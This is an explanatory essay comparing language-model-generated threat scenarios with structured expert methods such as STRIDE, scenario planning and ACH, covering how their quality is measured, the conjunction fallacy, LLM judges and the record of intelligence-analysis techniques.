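# How Machine-Generated Threat Scenarios Compare with Structured Expert Analysis

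## What is a threat scenario, and how do experts and language models write one?

A threat scenario describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, against what target and with what result. Security teams write threat scenarios to protect software, safety engineers to prevent accidents, intelligence analysts to anticipate hostile acts, and AI risk researchers to work out how an advanced system might cause a catastrophe. For decades, specialists wrote them by following set procedures. Since about 2023, developers have built tools that leave much of the writing to large language models, which are programs that answer written requests after being trained on large amounts of text. It is still unclear whether the resulting scenarios are better than the experts' own, add something to them or mislead analysts, partly because people want scenarios for different purposes.

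In cybersecurity the term has a narrow meaning. NIST's *threat scenario*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a set of separate threat events that come from one or more sources and are at least partly ordered in time. NIST's *threat event* covers any event or situation that could have undesirable consequences. A threat model is an organised set of threat scenarios for one system or risk, together with the assumptions behind them. NIST's *threat modeling* classifies building such a model as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence.

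### Flaws, futures and risks

In software, the purpose of a threat scenario is to find flaws in a design before an attacker does. A scenario is worth listing if it identifies something engineers can check and fix. Its probability matters less than one might expect. In *Threat Modeling*, a guide to the method that Microsoft's security engineers taught in 2006, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues point out that a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising at random may not matter in ordinary use, but an attacker can deliberately create the conditions for it.

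Scenario planning prepares an organisation for several possible futures without forecasting which will occur. The magazine *strategy+business* traces it to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The oil company Shell started a long-term planning activity in 1965 that drew on Kahn's method (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, *Case study how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, 2023). Wack (1985) observed in *Scenarios* that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors grew more frequent and sometimes dramatic. By then Shell's planners had several scenarios, including one in which producer states restricted the supply of oil, so the company's leaders had already thought that case through when the 1973 embargo came.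 This is the method's best-known success, but it was hardly a prediction, because in another of the scenarios no crisis occurred and growth continued.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the standards that planners apply. Each scenario must be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it must challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure. "Plausible" means only that the scenario could happen, and planners do not rank their three to five scenarios by likelihood.

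Risk analysts need the probabilities that scenario planners leave out. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, in which each s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. They objected to multiplying p by x to get a single number. For an online library, a one-in-ten chance of exposing 10 readers' records and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of exposing 10,000 both come to one record on average, but a librarian would treat the two risks differently.

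A list of scenarios should be complete but never is. Critics of an American reactor safety study had complained that the scenarios to worry about were the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a final category, "other", and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This includes the missing scenarios in the risk calculation but doesn't identify them, which helps explain the appeal of a language model that can keep proposing scenarios after the experts run out.

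Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to the same sequence. They develop scenarios for each systemic risk from an AI model, use those scenarios to model the risk, and then estimate its probability and severity. The scenarios also guide testing, because evaluators trying to find out what a model can do must at least match the skill of the misusers in the relevant scenario. A scenario may therefore go untested if nobody has written it down.

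### A login page, worked by hand

Threat modelling for software usually starts with a simplified picture of the system, typically a data flow diagram, and then applies a checklist such as STRIDE, according to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). The diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people and outside systems), processes (programs that handle data), data stores, and the data flows between them. A dotted line, called the trust boundary, marks where data passes between zones with different levels of trust.

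This section's example is a college library's website, taken from *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a guide by OWASP, a foundation that publishes advice on software security. Students, staff and librarians log in to the site, and librarians can also add new users. The data flow of a login begins when a student types a name and password into the login page. These cross the trust boundary between the internet and the college's web server, where a login process receives them. The process requests the matching record from a database over a private network. The database returns the record, and the process either opens a session for the student or rejects the login.

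One of Hernan and colleagues' rules of thumb for checking such a sketch is that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. The sketch above breaks this rule because it shows no source for the user records. It also needs the librarian who creates accounts and a flow from the librarian to the database. The omission matters because the power to create accounts is one of the things an intruder would most want.

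The analyst then asks how the system could be exposed to each of the six threats in STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat violates a property that the system should have. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, explains that Microsoft gave its developers a chart of the six because it used to ask them to brainstorm and found that this "works a lot better with some structure". This is the basic case for a structured method, though it rests on a practitioner's experience and not on an experiment.

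Not every question fits every element. In Microsoft's scheme, data flows and data stores face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities face spoofing and repudiation. A process faces all six. For the library's login process, the answers might look like this:

| Threat | Property at stake | Question about the login process | Resulting entry |
|---|---|---|---|
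| Spoofing | Authentication | Could someone pose as another user? | A stranger who has learned a student's password logs in as that student. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Could someone alter its data or code? | An insider with access to the server changes the login code so that it skips the password check. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Could someone deny having acted? | A librarian creates a false account and later denies it, and the site has no log to settle the matter. |
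| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Could it reveal something to the wrong person? | The error message shows an outsider which names have accounts. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Could someone stop it from working? | A flood of login attempts in exam week keeps students out. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Could someone gain rights they should not have? | A student logs in normally and receives a librarian's powers. |

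These entries are only candidates until someone checks whether the site keeps a log and what its error message reveals. The team then ranks the entries, chooses countermeasures and records everything in a document called the threat model. The document also lists assumptions, such as that the link to the database is private. If the college later moves the database to an outside host, the team will need to redo the entries for that link.

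Even an exercise this small takes a fair amount of judgement. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective" part of the diagram. They also concede that a full set of answers proves nothing about the whole system, because components that each resist a threat alone may not resist it when combined.

Other fields have their own structured expert methods. Safety engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find hazards from unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Analysts use ACH (Analysis of Competing Hypotheses) to weigh rival explanations against the same evidence. The Delphi method gathers estimates from a group of experts while limiting their influence on one another. The Futures Wheel traces the direct and indirect consequences of a change. Scenario planning, as used at Shell, prepares an organisation for futures it does not expect.

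### The same page, given to a language model

Automation is attractive mostly because it saves time. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a manual threat model takes weeks or months, while the tool it describes, built at the bank JP Morgan Chase, takes minutes. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Amazon Web Services, cites industry surveys in which organisations either skip threat modelling or reserve it for their most critical systems.

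A person or a program must first describe the library site to the model. Auspex starts from an architecture diagram drawn by a person. The model turns the diagram into prose, then into a list of key features and a list of the components in scope, and the user can correct the text at each stage. ThreatForest starts from the source code. One agent, a language model given tools and a single subtask, extracts the services, the login mechanisms and the data flows. An ordinary program then checks that no required field is empty, but it cannot check whether the contents are true. If the description leaves out the librarian's power to add users, the later steps have little information from which to recover it, just as an expert would with a poor diagram.

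The model next receives a prompt, which is a written instruction. ThreatForest's prompt requires every threat to include an actor, what the actor knows or can reach, an action, its impact and the final consequence. An entry for the library might read, "A student with an ordinary login can open the librarians' page and create false accounts, so that books go out on loan to people who do not exist." A fixed pattern like this, which people choose, makes entries easy to compare.

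Looser prompts give less predictable results. In May 2026 a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, criticized a threat model that Anthropic's Claude had written for a small web program. The prompt had told Claude to act as a senior security researcher but had named no method. The answer opened with a list of "assets at risk" that mixed targets, attack routes and impacts, and the post judged it "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". This is one critic's view of one answer, and the blog advertises training in threat modeling. The answer did identify real flaws in the program, but the post complained that the framing made them hard to act on and gave no sense of what a better analysis might have found.

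Auspex applies STRIDE at a different stage from the Microsoft method. In the Microsoft method, analysts ask the six STRIDE questions, and their answers are the threats. Auspex has the model write the threats first, then uses a separate prompt to assign STRIDE labels to them. The finished tables may look the same, but a label added afterwards cannot prompt anyone to think of a repudiation threat that the model did not write.

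Some tools also retrieve documents. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes a design in which software searches a store of design papers, threat catalogues and earlier threat models for the passages closest to the request and adds them to the prompt. People decide what goes into the store. The researchers expect poor or inconsistent documents to cause errors in the model's output, and too many documents to dilute the important details or exceed the length of text the model can process. In their first trial, which used ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and a deliberately simple setup, the request was so vague that the model responded with questions about whether to cover the whole system or one component, and which framework to follow.

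A developer can also assign personas and run the model more than once. Auspex offers its user three roles: an experienced threat modeller, a cloud security analyst or a network security analyst. *ACaM* (2026), a study of security in AI agents, uses several such arrangements as baselines. One runs five rounds of analysis in which each round receives all the earlier output, another replaces the rounds with five analyst personas, and a third adds a "second, independent" analyst told to search the code for evidence against the first one's findings. The second analyst's independence comes from its prompt. If both analysts run on the same underlying model, they are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different training.

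A more elaborate system does not necessarily produce better entries either. Leo and colleagues had a panel of language models rate the output of ThreatForest and of a single request to the same model. ThreatForest did clearly better on coverage and uniformity, but the single request matched or beat it on the quality of individual items.

Repeated runs produce overlapping lists of threats that have to be merged. This requires a rule for deciding whether, for example, "a stranger guesses a student's password" and "a stranger uses a password stolen from another site" are one threat or two. Kaplan and Garrick noticed the problem much earlier. They observed that what analysts call a scenario is really a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of every size. People choose the rule for merging, even when a program applies it, and that choice determines how many threats a tool is credited with finding.

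Human review is the last step, except in ThreatForest, which includes it at three points. At the third, the reviewer checks whether each threat makes sense, has the right priority or is a false alarm, and looks for what is missing. Review matters because the output can contain many false positives. When eight bank experts reviewed 246 scenarios that Auspex had generated with GPT-4 Turbo, they marked 85 (35%) as false positives. Each expert judged a system they had already modelled by hand. Longer output also takes more work to review. ThreatForest averages 12 threats per application, which a person can read carefully, but it breaks them down into about 240 attack steps.

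### Outperform, complement or distort

If machine-generated scenarios outperform expert analysis, then a model given the same system description as a group of competent experts should list more of the real threats and no more false ones. Judges who don't know which list is which could assess this, or the lists could be compared with flaws confirmed by other means. Risk estimates must meet a stricter test, because their probabilities have to agree with what later happens.

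The claim that machine-generated scenarios complement the experts' is weaker and probably easier to satisfy. It requires evidence that the tool finds valid threats the experts missed, and that experts with the tool do better than similar experts who spend the same time without it. Testimony is not quite enough. Most of the eight reviewers of Auspex agreed that it improved the experience of threat modelling, but nobody measured whether their threat models got better. Leo and colleagues call ThreatForest a complement to existing tools, but this describes how they intend people to use it.

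Distortion would show up in the analysts' judgments as much as in the lists. The evidence would be that people who see machine suggestions accept threats that do not exist, overlook threats they would have found alone, or mistake a fluent story for a probable one. The other two answers could also be true. A tool might list flaws in a login page better than a hurried team does and still mislead that team about which flaw to worry about.

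All these tests require an agreed way to tell a good threat model from a bad one. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no well-established measure existed, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues found no agreed benchmark in 2025. Crossman and colleagues had expert-made threat models for all eight of their bank systems, but could not score Auspex against them because the experts had not followed a common standard.

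## How can the quality of threat scenarios be measured?

Researchers usually score a threat model by comparing its threats with a list that an expert has written for the same system. Precision is the share of the model's threats that match one on the expert's list, and recall is the share of the expert's threats that appear in the model. Both are easy to calculate, but they depend on the expert's list being complete and correct.

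### Precision and recall

Suppose that experts list 20 threats to the college library's website and a language model lists 30, of which 12 match threats on the experts' list. The model's precision is 0.40 and its recall is 0.60, so it seems to have missed eight real threats and invented 18 false ones. But an unmatched entry may also be a real threat that the experts overlooked. Suppose, then, that reviewers go through the 18 unmatched entries and accept nine. The reference set grows to 29 threats, and the scores change:

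| | Against the experts' list | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats | 20 | 29 |
| Model's precision | 12/30 = 0.40 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| Model's recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 21/29 = 0.72 |
| Experts' recall | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/29 = 0.69 |

The model now has the higher recall, although neither list has changed. The new ranking depends on a single decision by the reviewers. If they had accepted only eight entries, the model and the experts would each have found 20 of 28. An incomplete reference set or a lenient reviewer can therefore put the wrong list ahead.

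The review in this example was also one-sided, because nobody re-examined the eight threats that only the experts had listed. If reviewers had rejected three of those, the experts' recall would have been 17 of 26 (0.65) and the model's 21 of 26 (0.81). It would be fairer to mix the two lists, hide who wrote each entry and apply one standard to all of them. The total would still leave out any threat that neither side thought of, so both recall figures would probably be too high.

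The score also depends on how a tool divides up its threats. If the model had split one of its matched threats into four entries, it would have had 15 matches in a list of 33, raising its original precision to 0.45 without finding anything new. Both measures also count every threat equally, so omitting the misuse of a librarian's power to create accounts lowers recall no more than omitting an overly informative error message.

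### Deciding what counts as a match

Experts and models rarely word a threat in the same way, so someone has to decide which entries match. *AegisShield* (2025), a paper on a threat-modelling tool that uses generative AI, automates this step. Software turns each threat into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a and b:

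cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. To reduce noise, the evaluation compared the tool's threats only with the experts' threats in the same STRIDE category, such as spoofing.

Measuring sentence similarity takes little effort and is repeatable, but similar sentences can describe different threats. "A student receives a librarian's powers" and "a librarian receives a student's powers" share almost all their words, but only the first is an elevation of privilege. *AegisShield* itself warns that some general-purpose embedding models often struggle to distinguish meanings in specific contexts. Comparing entries only within categories can also miss matches. If an expert files an altered login program under tampering and the tool files it under elevation of privilege, the software will never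 compare the two entries.

The scores also depend heavily on how the software represents the text. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, checked whether their 15 categories of workplace AI risk overlapped. The average similarity between categories was 0.01 when they compared distinctive words and 0.24 when they compared embeddings. A cut-off for a match, such as 0.8, therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced the score. More fundamentally, similarity to the experts' list rewards a tool for repeating the experts, so the nine valid threats that the experts missed in the library example would count against the model.

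Another option is to replace the experts' list with flaws that are known to exist because developers deliberately built them into applications meant for training. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* uses two of these applications as an answer key. It measures coverage, the share of known flaws that at least one listed threat describes. An expert still has to match each threat to a flaw, and the rule is fairly generous, since a threat also counts if it describes a condition that makes the flaw exploitable.

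Coverage is a form of recall, so listing hundreds of irrelevant threats doesn't lower a tool's score. The researchers defend this by arguing that a system has no fixed number of valid threats, so an entry that matches no planted flaw may still be valid. This is reasonable, but it ignores the time someone must spend reading the extra entries. People also already understand the planted flaws, so these are a weak test of whether a tool can find anything new.

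### Rating scenarios one at a time

Researchers cannot plant a flaw in a refugee crisis or in an AI system that does not exist yet, so they ask people to rate the quality of such scenarios directly. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, note that little research explains how to classify or ensure a scenario's quality.

Dilek Önkal and Mandeep Dhami have done some of the most relevant work on the techniques that intelligence analysts use to write scenarios. With colleagues, they have studied individual brainstorming, the "cone of plausibility" and the Simple Scenarios Technique, using the same five criteria each time. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rules for rating a scenario high, medium or low. A "driver" in these rules is a force that brings about an outcome.

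| Criterion | What a scenario needs for a "high" rating |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Drivers, outcomes, some assumptions and relevant background |
| Context, or relevance | At least three contexts, such as politics, the economy and security |
| Plausibility | Clear links between specific drivers, outcomes and assumptions |
| Coherence | No contradictions |
| Order effects, or transparency | The further effects of every outcome |

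In December 2015 the researchers asked 40 students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write scenarios for the next six months. The students had a short lesson in brainstorming and produced 135 scenarios. More than half of the scenarios rated high on each criterion, with 52% rating high on plausibility and 98.5% on coherence. Because almost all of them rated high on coherence, that criterion was of little use for choosing between scenarios.

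Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, gave the same task to people trained in that technique, who typically wrote a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Coherence was again the easiest criterion to satisfy. The type of scenario made no difference to quality, but the scenarios that people wrote first were more likely to rate high on context and order effects. Comparing an expert's first three scenarios with a sample from anywhere in a model's list of 30 may therefore be unfair.

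Önkal and Dhami (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, extended the work to that technique, which defence and security organisations often use because it is quick to learn. They again used migration as the subject, but this time also examined how quality related to the number of drivers in a scenario and to the indicators that analysts chose to monitor as signs that the scenario may be starting to come true.

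The refugee study is unusual because the researchers could check the scenarios against real events. Turkey took the decision a few weeks after the students wrote them. The students' first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, although nobody had asked for any, and 44% of them came true within six months. It is hard to know whether that is good, because most of the forecasts were general and the study had no baseline for how often such statements come true anyway. The study also did not test whether the scenarios with high ratings contained more accurate forecasts, which would be the most useful thing to know about the criteria.

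Four of the five criteria reward a writer for adding more background, a third context, another explicit link or a further effect. Even "plausibility" here measures how clearly a scenario connects its causes and outcomes. Someone can satisfy all the criteria without knowing much about Turkey. Language models produce this kind of elaboration easily, so they may score well for reasons that have little to do with whether their scenarios are likely.

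### Why a more believable scenario can be less probable

Plausibility is how believable a scenario seems to a reader, while probability is how likely it is to happen. Scenario planners ask only for plausibility, but raters may not distinguish between the two.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested how the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising" affect people's estimates. They showed 264 people recruited online diagrams of the forces behind Covid-19 deaths in England and British house prices, with a current figure for each. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a future date. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" ones and the rest for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for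 "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For deaths, the researchers found no significant difference between "probable" and "plausible", while "surprising" again produced a wider range. The participants were not experts in either subject. Still, a plausibility score of 4 out of 5 may partly reflect a judgement about probability, and readers cannot tell how much.

It would be an unreliable judgement, because people tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then chose which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Some 85% chose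 the second. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability, and on average 91% ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely symptom in the pair. The researchers asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

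The experiment closest to threat analysis took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "a suspension without an invasion". The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause for it.

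Motives have the same effect. Students who read about a businessman under police investigation gave a higher ranking to the statement that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than other students gave to the statement that he had killed an employee. Threat scenarios often include a motive too, and a short calculation shows what such details do to the probability. The figures here are invented:

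| Scenario for the library website, over one year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger logs in as a student. | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A stranger logs in as a student with a password stolen from another site. | 0.10 × 0.60 | 0.06 |
| A stranger logs in as a student with a password stolen from another site, in order to resell access to e-books. | 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.30 | 0.018 |

The last version reads most like a real case, but it is less than a fifth as probable as the first. The multiplication uses conditional probabilities, so 0.60 is the chance that, if a stranger logs in, the password came from another site. Each added detail lowers the total probability, even if that detail is quite likely.

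Critics have argued that people take "probable" in an everyday sense, closer to "believable", and so are not making a mathematical error. Tversky and Kahneman partly answered this with a bet that avoided the word "probability". They offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in rolls of a die, and 65% of those who played for real money chose a sequence that was certain to be less likely than another on the list. But the error becomes much less common when people consider how many cases out of a hundred fit each description. Whichever side is right, extra detail can raise a threat scenario's score while lowering its probability. Asking reviewers "in how many of 100 similar libraries would this happen?" is probably safer than asking how likely the scenario sounds.

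Specific scenarios are still more useful than vague ones, because an engineer can do more about a password stolen from another site than about "unauthorised access". Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probability, partly because people favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, and give too little weight to outcomes that can happen in many ways, each unlikely. An analyst who reads only polished attack stories could easily overrate a clever intrusion and underrate the many ordinary ways a library might lose its records.

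### When a language model does the rating

Human ratings are slow, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates scenarios in place of people. The workplace study by La Malfa and colleagues allows a comparison of the two. To anticipate the risks of AI agents in particular jobs, the researchers took descriptions of 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and gave them to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They prompted the model to consider failures of the agent, problems in how people work with the agent, and wider effects on organisations or society. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, with a limit of five per task.

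The researchers then recruited 45 workers from 10 occupations. Each rated 10 scenarios about their own occupation, on 10 measures with a scale from 1 to 5. La Malfa and colleagues describe this as 450 scenarios. Strictly, it is 450 sets of ratings, because 10 scenarios for each of 10 occupations makes 100 different scenarios, which four or five people rated on average. Google's gemini-3-flash rated all 8,356 on the same measures. These are the averages that the researchers report in their main results:

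| Measure | Workers | LLM judge | Judge minus workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 | +0.78 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 | +0.66 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 | −0.32 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 | −0.25 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 | −1.16 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 | −1.72 |

La Malfa and colleagues take the results as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded. They argue that workers found the scenarios believable and relevant, while the judge recognised familiar patterns from the vast amounts of text it was trained on. The study cannot confirm this explanation, though it may well be correct. The judge might use the ends of the scale more than people do. The workers, who were experts in their own jobs but not necessarily in AI risk, might also have found the scenarios fairly original because they had never thought much about AI agents. They did not rate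 any scenarios written by people, so we cannot tell whether 4.03 for plausibility is better or worse than an expert would get.

"Original" may also have meant different things to the two kinds of rater, and a score for one meaning can't replace a score for the other. A nurse can judge whether a risk is new to nurses on the ward, which may be what a hospital cares about. A researcher looking for risks that nobody has described needs to compare them with the existing literature, and a model's broad training data could help with that.

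On average, the judge gave higher scores than the workers for plausibility and lower scores for originality, so each measure would need its own correction. These corrections would work only if the judge and the workers agreed on which scenarios were better. Averages cannot show whether they agreed, because two raters can have the same average and rank the scenarios in opposite orders. Anyone who wants to automate scoring therefore needs to compare the two sets of ratings scenario by scenario.

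The researchers checked their judge against a second model, gpt-4o, on 370 scenarios. The two rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative, the models agreed on plausibility 98.9% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first judge's average of 4.81 means it must have given a 4 or a 5 to more than nine scenarios in ten. A second judge that gave every scenario a 4 without reading it would have agreed nearly as often. The second judge also came from the same company as the model that wrote the scenarios, although the researchers had picked the first from a different company because models tend to favour their own output.

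These differences matter when a score decides which scenarios people see. The judge's average originality score was 1.80, so if the workplace researchers had kept only scenarios that scored at least 3, at most 40% could have remained. A similar cut-off for plausibility would have removed almost none. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does use automated scores as a filter. GPT-5.4 wrote 100 candidate scenarios for testing AI agents in each of 16 types of risk, and each set was cut to 60 using another model's scores and fixed rules. The rules preserve variety by limiting how many similar scenarios are kept, and experts inspect a sample. In any process of this kind, a scoring error can still remove a good scenario before an expert sees it.

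LLM judges seem more dependable when they can check answers against a reference. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models can automate research on cyber threats, gave its judge a correct article, a candidate answer and scoring rules that senior security experts had helped to write. The judge had to justify each decision, and experts reviewed its judgments and explained its errors. After this calibration, it agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time. But comparing an answer with a correct article is a different task from deciding whether an imagined event is believable, so the result does not carry over to scenarios with no answer key.

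A judge without an answer key may also share the human tendency to find detailed scenarios more probable. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test in which a model called Jev had to decide whether it was more probable that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. Jev answered the original version of the problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version with the same logic incorrectly all 500 times. The most likely explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to a famous puzzle rather than the rule behind it. The test covered only one model and one edited question, and repeating the question 500 times shows only that the error is stable. Still, the result is a reason to test an LLM judge on unfamiliar pairs of short and detailed scenarios before trusting its scores.

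Rating scenarios individually also cannot show what a collection lacks. La Malfa and colleagues sorted their 8,356 generated scenarios into categories along with 222 real incidents and 11 documented failures of AI agents. The real cases led them to create a category for geopolitical and security risks, which none of the generated scenarios fit.

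## How well do structured expert methods work?

Researchers who score a machine's scenarios against an expert's list assume that the expert is reliable. Much of the evidence on that assumption comes from intelligence analysis, where agencies have taught structured methods for about two decades and psychologists have tested analysts on problems with known answers. The results are mostly disappointing, but they apply to some uses of the methods much more than to others.

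### Why intelligence agencies adopted the techniques

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. This error and the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to official reviews and then to reforms meant to reduce bias in analysts' thinking. Richards Heuer and Jack Davis, who developed methods for the intelligence agencies, had already introduced structured analytic techniques as optional aids. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made these techniques mandatory, and Britain and other Western countries adopted similar reforms. The act refers to "alternative analysis", which was then a common name for these methods.

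The US government's guide divides the techniques into three groups. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions and arguments, contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques produce new perspectives and scenarios. Each technique is meant to counter a known weakness in thinking, such as settling on the first explanation that seems good enough. Heuer and Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to fix a proven problem in human thinking and appears to do so. Face validity is a sensible reason to try a technique, but it doesn't show that the technique works.

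The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the current rules for American intelligence analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced the original 2007 version. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, show why the analysis matters to its readers, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgements, be accurate, and use visual material where it helps.

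Two of these standards matter especially for threat scenarios. Analysts should assess plausible alternatives when an unlikely event could have a large impact, and should name the signs that would make each alternative more or less likely. They must also use fixed terms for probability, such as "unlikely" for 20–45% and "very unlikely" for 5–20%. The current directive requires "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias" but does not name ACH or any other structured technique.

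### How ACH works

ACH, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, is one of the best known of the techniques. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes it as a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against them.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
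4. Remove the evidence that does not help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis and draw a tentative conclusion.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would confirm or change it.

The analyst fills in the matrix one row at a time, comparing one piece of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next piece. This order is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer.

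Suppose the college library finds 40 false accounts on its website. It considers three explanations: an outsider stole a librarian's password, the librarian created the accounts, or a software fault produced them. The ratings below are invented and run from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).

| Evidence | Outsider | Librarian | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the accounts came from one librarian's login. | +2 | +2 | 0 |
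| That librarian had typed the password into a fake login page. | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| The login came from a computer outside the college. | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Nobody has used the accounts. | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| The accounts date from a week in term. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−3** | **−1** |

The analyst removes the last item of evidence because it fits all three hypotheses equally well. The score for a hypothesis h is then the sum of its negative ratings,

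S(h) = Σ min(r, 0),

where r is the rating of each remaining piece of evidence. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, so here ACH favours the software fault. Most readers would probably suspect the outsider, who has three strong pieces of evidence in favour. The rule ignores all three because it does not count positive ratings.

The sixth step might keep the analyst from making a mistake here. An intruder could be waiting before using the accounts, so the −2 for the outsider should perhaps be −1. That change alone ties the outsider with the software fault, which also shows how much the answer can depend on one rating.

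Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white". However, most intelligence questions concern particular events, and one contrary fact seldom rules out an explanation of such an event.

Probability theory treats the evidence differently. If the pieces of evidence e₁ to eₙ are independent of one another once we know which hypothesis is true, Bayes' theorem gives

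P(h | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(h) × P(e₁ | h) × … × P(eₙ | h).

Here both supporting and opposing evidence count. The first term, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the evidence. For the library, it would reflect how often outsiders steal passwords compared with how often software creates 40 accounts by mistake. The ACH matrix does not require the analyst to consider this probability.

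The ratings are also imprecise. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. They differ only in how readily they use the −2 rating, so their scores for B are −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst therefore favours A, the second has a tie, and the third favours B.

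### How little the agencies had tested

More than a decade after the Iraq failure, the agencies still did not know whether the techniques improved their work. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, concluded that the agencies had made "little effort" to find out. In interviews in 2014, managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods indicated that none of their agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or with what effect. The agencies reviewed samples of their reports for quality, but these reviews didn't assess accuracy, even though it is one of the directive's standards.

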